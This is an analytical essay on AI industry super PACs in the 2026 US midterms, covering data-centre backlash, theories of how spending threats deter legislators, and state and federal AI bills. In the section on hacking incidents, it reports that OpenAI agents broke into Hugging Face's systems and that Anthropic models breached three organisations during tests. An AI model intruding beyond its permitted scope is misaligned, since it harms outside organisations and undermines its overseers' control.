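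Paige Cognetti's campaign in Pennsylvania shows how local candidates made the argument. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) quotes her comparing data-centre developers with companies that "took what they wanted and left us with their mess". In a region with a history of mining, this was an argument about outsiders and the land, and it would have worked almost as well against a chemical plant. Miller and colleagues count Cognetti, Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin and two other Pennsylvania Democrats, Bob Brooks and Bob Harvie, among the winners who used the issue.

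Manny Rutinel's campaign in Colorado's 8th district was closer to the dispute between the super PACs. He had promoted state AI laws in the legislature and made that record central to his bid for Congress. His victory shows that a candidate can run on AI rules and win a competitive district, but the rules may not have gained him votes, since he was challenging a vulnerable Republican in a very good year for Democrats. In Michigan's 7th district, William Lawrence built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. He won too, but the result doesn't show which of the two positions voters were supporting.

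Winners' campaigns are a biased sample because nearly every Democrat in a close race did well. It is more useful to compare Democrats who stressed data centres with those who did not. *Reason* cites an analysis posted on X in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse. Shortly before the election, campaign operatives in both parties told the *New York Post* that the message was performing poorly.

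The finding may simply reflect Democrats using the issue mostly in states where they were expected to struggle, such as Texas and Ohio. The comparison means little unless it accounted for how Republican each place was. Reason suggests another explanation, that attacking data centres no longer set a Democrat apart if Republican candidates had also turned against them.

That second explanation bears on the last condition in *The American Voter*, that voters must see a difference between the parties. In Navigator's September poll, many people trusted neither party on AI and data centres. But NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a Hart Research exit poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points. The environmental group Climate Power, which wants Democrats to campaign on the subject, published the result.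 Some of that lead probably reflects how unpopular Republicans were on every issue that month. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres voted Democratic, but the same would be true of almost any group with a grievance in 2026.

### Electricity bills and frontier models

Most of these voters, who were the angriest about AI, wanted to stop or slow local building. Neither of the two large AI networks campaigned for that, and the super PACs mostly did not address the issue.

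People who oppose data centres mostly cite the effects on utilities and neighbourhoods, not how AI models behave. In Navigator's poll, the leading concern was that the facilities would use too much energy and raise utility bills, chosen by 44 per cent, followed by scarce water at 38 per cent. Local critics in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* complained about noise and falling property values. The November measures reflected the same concerns. According to The National Law Review, most commonly they capped electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, while others dealt with the size of a site or the tax incentives a town could offer.

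A developer could satisfy many of these voters without changing anything about its AI. Russell and colleagues found in December that the most popular approach to building data centres was to protect consumers from higher costs and environmental harm. A company could do this by paying for its own power plant and recycling its water. Voters can also oppose data centres and still support Leading the Future's main goal. The White House's March proposal would override state laws on AI development but leave zoning to the states, so a voter could get both a local ban on data centres and a federal ban on state laws like the RAISE Act.

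However, CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. For some people, a data centre is the only part of the AI industry they can vote against. The correlation could also come from party loyalty or a general dislike of large technology companies. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which views of data centres shifted when the question connected them with Trump.

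Crowell & Moring's survey of likely legislation also lists bills on the energy and water use of data centres separately from bills on the safety of frontier models. A member of Congress who won by attacking high electricity prices can follow through by supporting only the data-centre bills.

### What the hacking incidents added

Incidents in the summer of 2026 gave people a reason to worry about the models themselves. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents are much closer to what the RAISE Act covers than complaints about water are.

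By October, 73 per cent of respondents to the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, including majorities in every party and age group. Fewer saw a high risk to many jobs (65 per cent) or a high risk of human extinction (33 per cent). People find hacking easier to believe in than extinction, and a law on testing or incident reporting could plausibly reduce the risk of hacking.

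It is much harder to show that the incidents made AI matter more to voters. Navigator's figure for AI as a priority doubled between December and September, but that period also included the fights over data centres and a sharp rise in energy prices. Blue Rose Research had already found AI rising faster than any other issue in March, four months before the attack on Hugging Face. A poll that asked the same question in June and August could have shown whether there was a jump. The 73 per cent figure comes from a single poll with nothing earlier to compare it with, and people may have feared AI hacking just as much in the spring.

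I think the incidents mainly changed what worried people who were concerned about AI, and had less effect on how many of them let that concern decide their vote.

### What the networks' advertisements were about

Most of the time, AI committees did not try to turn this concern into votes or to calm it. The Los Angeles Times found that both networks had largely avoided producing ads that mentioned AI, and The Texas Tribune found that most of these committees' ads in Texas did not mention it either. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists health care, the cost of living and corruption as the ads' usual subjects.

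These are the impressions of people who watched many of the advertisements, and none is backed by a count. The Tech Oversight Project's library of the advertisements would make a count fairly easy. Two people could code each advertisement by subject, then weight the results by money to show how much of the spending went on messages about AI. New York would need separate treatment because both networks did discuss AI rules in the fight over Bores.

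Some of the committees' advertisements had little to do with AI. American Mission's spot for the Texas Republican Chris Gober called him a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight". Its closest reference to AI was a line about investing in Texas technology to "defeat China". Another American Mission advertisement promised, among other things, that Jessica Steinmann would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and lower the cost of living. An AI committee's spot for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, praised her for standing up to drug companies.

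The silence was more surprising in Utah, where voters were arguing about a huge data centre planned near the Great Salt Lake. Both candidates in the 3rd district's Republican primary had called for more openness about the project. Public First's side spent more than $950,000 supporting Celeste Maloy, who had worked on AI policy in Congress. One of its advertisements quoted Trump saying that she "will never let you down".

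The simplest explanation is that AI's unpopularity made it a bad subject for a committee funded by AI investors. This fits Leading the Future, but it doesn't fully explain Public First, which held the popular position and so had reason to talk about AI often.

Low salience explains both. A committee with half a million dollars to spend on a little-known candidate wants the message that will win the most votes. In a Republican primary, that is usually Trump's approval, and in a Democratic one it may be drug prices. A message about AI safeguards could have 70 per cent support and still win fewer votes than either, because few people choose a nominee on that basis. Fairshake had reached the same conclusion about crypto in 2024. Public First also had another reason to avoid the subject, since any advertisement attacking AI companies risked drawing attention to the $20 million it had received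 from one.

The exception fits this account because Bores was already known for the RAISE Act, which made AI a natural subject for advertisements on both sides. Public First told voters in one advertisement that he wrote the law to "hold big tech accountable".

### Who gains when an issue gets loud

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that the audience for a conflict affects who wins it. He compared politics to a street fight with a crowd watching. The crowd is usually much larger than the two people fighting, so the result depends on whether bystanders join in and whose side they take. The stronger fighter is already winning and wants everyone to stay out, while the weaker one has every reason to call for help. In politics, a business that is getting its way in private prefers to keep it that way, and its opponents try to make the matter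 public.

Schattschneider argued that widening a conflict changes the balance between the sides, so a side that expects to lose has little to fear from trying. He did not claim that bystanders always help the weaker side. They can make things worse for it, and whoever brings them in cannot control what they do.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) applies a similar idea to companies. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which managers cared about intensely and voters hardly noticed. Politicians deferred to the managers, who had the expertise and the lobbyists, and managers mostly got the rules they preferred. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians start to fear voters and business loses much of that advantage. His example was executive pay, which had drawn too much public attention for companies to manage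 in this way.

Both arguments imply that the AI industry should have kept its dispute with state legislators quiet, which makes Leading the Future's publicity hard to explain. The network announced its budget at its launch and publicly named its first target, a candidate in Manhattan, where much of the American press works. Other legislators have to know about a threat for it to deter them. The network seems to have wanted politicians, but not voters, to pay attention to the dispute, which may be why it publicised its budget but left AI out of its advertisements.

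Bores and his allies claim that the spending ended that silence. There is reasonably good evidence that it did so among journalists, donors and politicians, because the attacks plainly drew their attention to his race.

The claim is weak for ordinary voters. Few of them can have learned about AI policy from advertisements that did not mention it. In Navigator's September poll, 60 per cent of "passive" news consumers, who follow little news and are the least likely to have read about super PACs, opposed a local data centre, compared with 58 per cent of people overall. Opposition was strongest in the Midwest, where companies were building heavily. Polling by the Rainey Center, a policy group, found that the share of voters "very aware" of data-centre construction rose from 37 per cent in February to 45 per cent in May, as one would expect when more towns were receiving proposals.

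The public did join the conflict over AI, much as Schattschneider would predict, but it did so because of its electricity bills. He also warned that a large new conflict can push an older one aside by dividing people along different lines, and that the people who cared about the older one may then be ignored. In 2026, supporters of frontier-model rules gained millions of potential allies whose first demand was for something other than those rules.

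Culpepper's argument holds up better if data centres and rules for frontier models are treated as separate issues. Data centres had become a prominent public issue by November, and the industry lost 40 of 41 votes despite its money. Rules for frontier models still drew fairly little public attention. The industry's best result on those rules came from a negotiation that few voters followed, in which Governor Hochul and the legislature replaced the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act with a milder law.

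In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, a heavy defeat for the industry at a time when hardly any voters ranked AI as a priority. State officials and legislators from both parties had objected to losing their powers. Organised opponents can therefore defeat the industry even on an issue that few voters prioritise.

### How to find out how many votes moved

A rough calculation puts a limit on the effect. If 3 per cent of voters put AI data centres first, as in NBC's October poll, and a third of those switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of it, the switch by 1 per cent of voters would have moved the margin by two points. That could have decided a seat as close as Colorado's 8th district was in 2024. To produce Brown's 4.9-point lead in Ohio, about 2.5 per cent of voters would have had to switch. That is nearly all of the 3 per cent, and many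 of them must have preferred Brown already.

The real number could be higher. Ohio has more than 250 data centres, and people there probably cared more than the national average. An issue that voters rank second or third can also tip a close decision. Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,012 likely voters, recorded both the biggest and second-biggest issue, which captures such concerns better. AI may also have changed minds through prices. Someone who blamed a data centre for a higher electricity bill might have told a pollster that the cost of living was the top issue, and no ranking question would then record AI.

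Interviewing the same voters more than once would help here, as it would have in the Bores race. A panel that began in the summer of 2025 would show who switched their vote to the other party and whether they had become more worried about AI than similar voters who did not switch. But if one voter in a hundred switched because of AI, a panel of 5,000 would include only about 50 of them, and more panelists than that would misremember how they had voted.

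An experiment can separate the effect of AI from that of everything else voters disliked in 2026. In a conjoint survey, researchers show people pairs of invented candidates whose party, record and positions vary at random, and ask which one they would vote for. Because the positions are random, researchers can measure how much a policy changes a candidate's support by comparing candidates who back it with those who don't. A survey of 3,000 people, each judging ten pairs, could detect an effect of one or two percentage points.

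The candidates' positions would have to include a halt to local data centres, lower electricity bills and safety rules for frontier models as separate items. If the halt gained a candidate five points and the safety rules gained half a point, Public First would know that it had been spending on the wrong message, or on one that needed much more explaining. The same survey could describe some candidates as backed by an AI company's super PAC and vary the company. That would test the claim that industry money is a liability much more fairly than a question that mentions nothing else.

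Researchers could test whether anger over data centres moved votes between candidates by comparing the towns that voted on data centres with similar neighbouring towns that had no measure on the ballot. If it did, the towns with measures should have swung further to the Democrats between 2024 and 2026. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, where every voter also had Brown and Husted on the ballot, so the comparison could begin there once the precinct results are complete.

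## Whether the threat of spending changed what legislators did

A committee that changes few elections can still change laws if legislators fear it. Leading the Future ran its one big attack campaign against Alex Bores, but every member of Congress and thousands of state legislators could read about it. The prospect of hostile spending can deter legislators even if nobody spends the money. This deterrence is harder to detect than a changed election result, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill gives the committee no reason to buy an advertisement.

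### How a threat can work without spending

Economists have long wondered why American interest groups spend so little on politics relative to the value of the policies they seek. By a government estimate, the sugar industry gained over $1 billion from federal subsidies and trade barriers in 1998, while its political committees gave $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) suggests that recorded contributions are only the visible part of a group's influence, because the group can also threaten to fund an opponent.

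Their model has two candidates and one special interest group, which cares about a single policy and does not mind who wins.

1. The group tells each candidate what it will pay, and makes the payments depend on what both candidates promise. In earlier models a payment depended only on the recipient's own promise.
2. Each candidate decides how far to support the group's policy. Support loses votes among people who follow the issue, while campaign money wins votes among people who go by impressions.
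3. If a candidate refuses, her opponent gets the largest sum the group can give.
4. She therefore gives way up to the point where a further concession would cost her more votes than the money would.

Suppose the group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and would have given her opponent $10,000 if she had refused. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off, so she concedes as much as she would for a $12,000 gift from a group that could not make threats. The weaker candidate makes $8,000 worth of concessions to keep her rival's gift at $2,000 instead of $10,000. The group gets $20,000 worth of concessions for $2,000.

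In the model, an interest group does best in a close race by threatening both candidates, which wins concessions from both without paying either. In a lopsided race, it does best by concentrating on the likely winner, with both payments and threats. The model therefore predicts that special interest money will go mainly to safe winners and hardly ever to both sides of a race. House elections from 1984 to 1990 fit both predictions. Even where the winner took 51 per cent or less, only 7.4 per cent of these groups' money went to contributions that cancelled each other out, while standard models predicted close to 100 per cent.

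Before 2010, legal limits kept threats of spending small. A political committee could give a candidate at most $10,000 per election cycle. Eleven of the sugar industry's 17 committees had that much in reserve, so together they could threaten each House winner with $110,000. Court rulings in 2010 removed the limit on independent spending. Chamon and Kaplan concluded that this would give interest groups more influence, although the largest might spend less because a threat alone could be enough.

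Leading the Future resembles the group in the model. It mostly supported safe winners in both parties and had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. A committee that only wanted to win seats had little reason to keep so much money while its candidates were losing, but a reserve makes a threat believable. A simpler explanation is that the network may have held back the money because it decided that advertising for an unpopular industry would not help its candidates.

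The attack on Bores does not fit Chamon and Kaplan's model, which assumes that everyone knows what the group will do, so candidates give in and the group never has to carry out its threat. Legislators could not know whether a new committee was serious, and an expensive attack was one way to show them that it was. The model also leaves out primaries, where the AI committees were most active, and rival groups such as Public First. The evidence for it is indirect because it comes from patterns of giving, and Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document.

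### A legislator's calculation

A hypothetical state senator in a safe seat is deciding whether to sponsor an AI safety bill. Sponsoring it would raise her chance of renomination by 1 percentage point, because some primary voters would like it. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an industry committee would respond by spending $1 million against her, which would cut her chance of renomination by 10 points. Her expected loss is 0.2 × 10, or 2 points, which is more than the 1 point she would gain. If she cares only about keeping her seat, the threat stops her from sponsoring the bill without the committee spending anything.

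| Situation | Gain from sponsoring | Chance of an attack | Damage if attacked | Expected loss | Does she sponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 point | 20% | 10 points | 2 points | No |
| She doubts the committee will bother | 1 point | 5% | 10 points | 0.5 points | Yes |
| A rival committee promises to defend her | 1 point | 20% | 4 points | 0.8 points | Yes |
| More voters care about AI | 3 points | 20% | 10 points | 2 points | Yes |

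Public First's founders wanted to create the third situation, and the campaigners against AI money wanted to create the fourth. The legislator acts on her beliefs, whether or not they are accurate. If she had read the research on political advertising and estimated the damage at 3 points, her expected loss would be 0.6 points and she would sponsor the bill. A committee can therefore deter legislators it could not defeat if they overestimate its influence.

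The same $1 million can threaten fifty senators at once, but if all fifty sponsor the bill, the committee can attack only one of them. In late October, Leading the Future's $34 million would have paid for about four campaigns the size of the one against Bores. The threat should work best on a bill's lead author, whom a committee can single out, and on co-sponsors unwilling to risk much for the bill. It should be least effective on votes like the 99–1 Senate vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, in which nearly every senator voted the same way.

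### What research has found about access and returns

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) reports an experiment on what donors get from officials. It was run with CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking co-sponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, and asked each to meet about a dozen local CREDO members. All of these members had given money to campaigns, but the emails described them as donors to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as constituents to the rest.

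A member of Congress or a chief of staff agreed to meet groups described as donors in 8 of 64 offices (12.5 per cent), compared with 3 of 127 offices (2.4 per cent) for the other groups. The share of groups that got a meeting with anybody differed much less, at 48 per cent for those described as donors and 43 per cent for the others, so the word "donors" mainly changed how senior the official was.

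Kalla and Broockman suggest that an official may agree to meet donors partly to stop them from funding an opponent, which is the motive in Chamon and Kaplan's model. Their experiment cannot separate that motive from the hope of a gift, and it did not show that access changes laws. Nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same share in each group, but Kalla and Broockman say that is too few to learn much from about the effect on legislation.

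Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez's *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* found no evidence that municipalities in five states treated donors' freedom-of-information requests better than other people's. This is compatible with donors getting easier access to congressional meetings, because towns are legally required to answer records requests, while congressional offices have no duty to grant meetings.

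AI donors have reason to want access to the five-member House Democratic commission on AI. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that Ron Conway, a donor to Leading the Future's Democratic arm, and his wife gave $44,000 to a fundraising committee for Zoe Lofgren of California, a commission member, and $14,000 to her campaign. But Lofgren had sided with the technology industry for years, so the Conways may simply have been supporting an ally.

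Research on whether political contributions win favourable policy has mostly used share prices, since such policy should make a company worth more. In a 2020 study, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch examined nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than thirty years. They compared firms that had contributed to narrow winners with firms that had contributed to narrow losers. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Their share prices were almost identical after the elections, and this held both before and after *Citizens United*. The researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3 per cent of a firm's value. A smaller gain could still be a good return, because 0.3 per cent of a $100 billion company is $300 million.

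Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, studied close special elections and got a different answer. Firms that had backed the winner did better by 1.7 to 6.8 per cent of their equity value. But Fowler and his colleagues' much larger sample deserves more weight.

Their result is stronger evidence that contributions do not buy favours than that threats do not deter legislators. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, an interest group in a close race threatens both candidates and gets equal concessions from each, so its value should not change on election night, whoever wins. Changes in campaign finance rules offer a better test, because a ruling that lets groups spend more also lets them make bigger threats. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examined share prices around the dates of key campaign finance decisions and found no apparent effect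 on the firms concerned. This suggests that threats are not worth much to the average firm, though an industry facing its first major regulation may have more to gain than most.

### State legislatures after August 2025

State legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, who was speaking in June (Fortune, 2026). This suggests that Leading the Future did not frighten legislators generally, since that should have led them to introduce fewer bills after it launched. Some of the bills were strict, including ones in Maryland and Michigan that, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, would make AI developers liable for defective designs.

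The number of bills is a weak test, however, because introducing a bill is easy. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that states enacted in 2025, out of more than a thousand proposals. An industry committee cares most about the few bills that would bind the largest developers.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which adopted the safety requirements of the California and New York laws and added that developers must hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own policies. According to Fortune, the bill was on Governor JB Pritzker's desk by mid-June 2026. Leading the Future had named Illinois as one of its first four states, and its Democratic arm had advertised in congressional primaries there in March. The legislature still went further than New York had. The threat of spending may have made the bill milder, since the auditor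 would apply the company's own standards, but the fact that legislators copied existing laws explains that just as well.

California's legislature passed SB 53, its main AI safety law, less than three weeks after Meta announced a super PAC for state races there. Two other California bills are weaker evidence of how legislators responded to the threat of spending. SB 813, in its first version, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required people who audit AI systems to register with the state. Legislators introduced both in February 2025, six months before the AI super PACs existed, and neither became law that year. Many bills in Sacramento take two years or fail, so the slow progress of these two does not show that legislators feared a super PAC. The industry also had less reason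 to fight SB 813 than most AI bills.

Colorado looks more like a case of legislators backing down. In May 2026 they rewrote the state's 2024 law on businesses' use of AI before it had taken effect. But pressure to change the law predated the super PACs. Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it, businesses had lobbied for changes ever since, and a special session in August 2025 had postponed the law's start to the end of June 2026. Trump had also criticised the law in the December 2025 order that set up a task force to sue states. Colorado was not among Leading the Future's first four states. Lobbying, the governor's doubts and the prospect of a federal lawsuit are enough to explain the rewrite.

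Federal pressure also best explains most of the stalled bills in Republican states. The Associated Press' *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) attributes the failure of bills in Louisiana and Missouri to resistance from the administration. The administration also had financial leverage, since its July 2025 AI Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* suggests this could have a chilling effect.

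The effect of the threat is less clear in Florida. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted parental controls on children's use of AI and a ban on using people's likenesses without permission. The state Senate passed his bill overwhelmingly, but it failed in the House. In April, Leading the Future announced its first endorsements for state legislatures. All were Republicans, including the speakers of the Florida and Michigan houses, according to The Hill. A speaker largely controls which bills reach a vote, so a speaker's support can matter more than that of dozens of ordinary members. The endorsement of Florida's speaker, Daniel Perez, seems to have come after the House let the bill fail, which makes it look like a reward. But Perez had also been quarrelling with DeSantis over other matters for more than a year, and Trump opposed state AI laws, so he had reasons to stop the bill anyway.

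In Republican states, Trump and the AI investors wanted the same thing, so their effects are hard to separate. The effect of the money is easier to isolate in Democratic states, because Democratic legislators have little to fear from Trump's disapproval. Illinois is the best example, and the committees' money did not stop the bill there.

### What legislators said about fear

The best-documented case of a legislator under pressure is Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and former Google employee. Early in 2026 he introduced a bill that would have required AI companies to have child safety protocols. The White House helped block it, according to the Associated Press. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, summarising another outlet's report, adds that the industry had pressed him to abandon it. He then ran for the state Senate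 and defeated an incumbent whom Leading the Future supported. He said the landscape "has changed dramatically" and plans to revive the bill.

The election money came too late to explain why Fiefia dropped his bill, and he won despite it. Other Utah legislators have now seen a sponsor of AI regulation beat the network's candidate in a Republican primary.

Fiefia also had backers. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that Encode AI gave his campaign $10,000 in January, days before he introduced a bill it supported. Encode AI had also registered lobbyists in Nebraska and Tennessee shortly before Republicans introduced similar bills there. A donation just before a bill deserves the same suspicion whether or not it comes from the industry. But Fiefia had made AI regulation a central part of his campaign, so Encode AI, like the Conways, was probably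 supporting someone who already agreed with it.

Fortune reported that the sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat against state laws. She and Bores both went ahead despite the threats, but legislators who gave way have little reason to say so. A senator who dropped a bill for fear of an attack campaign would probably tell reporters that the bill needed more work.

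Most claims about whether legislators fear the spending come from advocates. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, which tracks Leading the Future's spending, told The New Republic in September (*Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*) that the network had begun with the crypto industry's strategy to "spend big and early to scare people into line", and was now "on the back foot". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit after the election that members would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters". Both men want stricter rules and have an interest in persuading legislators that the spending is no longer a threat.

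### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

The main bill in Congress on advanced AI models is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, in June or July 2026 (accounts differ). The bill would have a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess AI developers, with requirements that depend on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring.

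A power to halt development goes well beyond the RAISE Act, yet several legislators behind this and similar proposals had the industry's support. Industry committees had helped Obernolte, and Leading the Future had endorsed Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill. It had also endorsed Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, who announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. That act would direct a federal agency to develop standards for controlling AI agents.

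The network's support did not keep these recipients quiet about AI safety, but the network may have wanted something else. Critics told The New Republic that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would override state laws, which would give Leading the Future the single national standard it had asked for. Events also pushed legislators to act. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month.

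None of these bills passed before the election, but Congress often fails to act for reasons unrelated to donors. In June, Michigan Public described AI legislation as stalled "along with nearly everything else". In September, when the House had one week left before its election break, Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush it. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that only a relatively toothless measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing before November. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill on energy permits that would also protect ratepayers from the costs of data centres.

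Democrats then won control of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 senators to 44. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would use floor preemption, which overrides only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

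Such a floor would leave the patchwork of state laws in place, so the rewrite moved the bill away from Leading the Future's central aim within weeks of the election. The obvious reason is the Democrats' new majority, which means Trahan no longer needs Republican votes in the House. She will have to reintroduce the bill in January anyway, because pending bills lapse when a Congress ends.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills. Joining commits members to very little, but they did so even though it publicly identifies them as interested in AI safety, which makes them easier to target.

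### Recipients who departed from the funders' line

Byron Donalds is the clearest case of a candidate who went against the network after it helped him. It advertised for him in the Florida governor's race, and he later came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed, according to NDTV Profit. He will take office in January and would not face re-election until 2030, so a threat to spend against him would have little force for years.

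Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat whom Think Big praised for fighting MAGA, was one of the network's top beneficiaries. After winning, he called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". He departed less from the network's position than Donalds did, because Leading the Future also says it wants federal rules. He and the network will actually disagree only if he supports rules it considers too strict or refuses to override state laws. Jimmy Panetta of California, another Democrat whom Think Big supported, was closer to the network's position, mentioning concerns about AI but stressing "preserving American innovation and competitiveness".

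Public statements are an imperfect guide to what a politician will do. Espinosa, Galletta and colleagues (2025) found in *Sleeping with the enemy?* that when an international event made ties to a foreign government a political liability, politicians with close ties to that government became less willing than others to praise it in speeches. AI companies had become awkward allies by November 2026, so one would expect McAdams or Panetta to keep some distance from them even if they intend to vote as the network hopes. Their votes on preemption in 2027 will be better evidence than their election-night statements.

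### Why blocking is easier than passing

A federal bill normally has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then be signed by the president, so its opponents need to win at only one of these five stages to stop it. Suppose a bill has a 70 per cent chance at each stage. Its overall chance is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. An opponent who halves the chance at one stage cuts the overall chance to about 8 per cent, while a supporter who makes one stage certain raises it only to about 24 per cent.

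Even with their new majorities, Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoes a bill, they will need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members to override the veto. In September Trump dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". While he holds that view, the industry has little need to threaten members of Congress with campaign spending.

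The same rules also make preemption harder to pass. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". He advised any "failed candidate" who was serious about regulation, apparently meaning Bores, to build a broad coalition. CNBC reports that the network had opposed Bores largely because he wanted a stricter RAISE Act than the one that became law.

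State governments face fewer obstacles to passing laws. Where one party holds the governorship and both chambers, it can pass a law in a single session without votes from the other party, and Democrats gained that control in six more states in November. Deterrence would therefore be most useful to the industry in state legislatures, where a few nervous members of the majority can decide whether a bill passes. "We need state legislators who will champion our tech future," Brian Baker, a strategist for Meta's national committee, said in a statement quoted by Future Caucus.

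### Evidence that would show deterrence

Sponsorship is a better measure than final votes, because the easiest way for a legislator to respond to the threat is not to sponsor a bill at all. Researchers could compare how many legislators sponsored AI safety bills before and after August 2025 in the four states that Leading the Future named at launch, and in similar states that it did not name. If sponsorship grew more slowly in the named states, that would suggest the threat had deterred legislators. However, four states is a small sample, and New York and California differ from all other states in how much AI legislation they already had.

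A better comparison is between state senators who faced election in 2026 and those who did not. In many states, senators serve four-year terms and only half of them stand at each election, so a schedule set long before determined who faced a primary in 2026 and who would not until 2028. If the committees deterred legislators, senators up for election in 2026 should have sponsored fewer AI safety bills than their colleagues, and the gap should have been wider than in earlier election years. There should be no similar gap for bills that the industry had little interest in. With about 500 senators in each group, a fall in the share sponsoring AI safety bills from 12 per cent to 7 would be large enough to detect.

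Researchers could also look for legislators who removed their names from bills, or weakened their drafts, in the weeks after Bores lost on 23 June. Most legislatures had finished their sessions by then, so the 2027 session is the first real opportunity to look for such changes. A sponsor of a strict bill who returns with a milder one may have been deterred, and anonymous interviews with sponsors' staff could help establish the reason for the change.

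An experiment using Kalla and Broockman's method could test Public First's promise of protection. An advocacy group looking for sponsors could write to several hundred state legislators and tell a random half that a well-funded committee has promised to defend people who regulate AI. If more of that half agreed to sponsor a bill, that would suggest fear of attack had been holding some legislators back. The group would need legal advice before writing, because a letter that seemed to offer campaign spending in return for sponsorship could amount to bribery.

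## What the campaign cost its backers

A committee can threaten legislators only as long as legislators believe its donors will keep giving. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told colleagues he had no plans to give more to Leading the Future, and the investor Ron Conway had said he would not donate again.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Leading the Future tells the *New York Times* that a second $25 million from Brockman and his wife Anna will arrive by the end of March |
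| May | OpenAI employees question the company's links to the super PAC |
| 5 May | A watchdog files a complaint about the network's payments |
| 1 June | OpenAI publishes a statement distancing itself from the group |
| 11 June | Brockman tells staff he has no plans to give more |
| 23 June | Alex Bores loses the New York primary |
| July | OpenAI employees pool money for Guardrails Alliance |
| 30 September | The *New York Times* reports Brockman's withdrawal |
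| By 5 October | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says AI money in politics is not working |
| Mid-October | Conway breaks with the group |

### Pressure inside OpenAI

In February, an online campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions because Brockman and his wife had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump. Some OpenAI employees thought the donations were larger than the company's interests required, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which relays reporting by Wired. The boycott was about Trump, so it was not really a cost of the campaign against state AI laws.

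In the spring, OpenAI employees complained about Leading the Future itself. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify its relationship with the group. Employees were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. OpenAI withdrew its support for that bill and endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill that requires outside audits. Leading the Future's non-profit, Build American AI, also endorsed SB 315 after it had passed.

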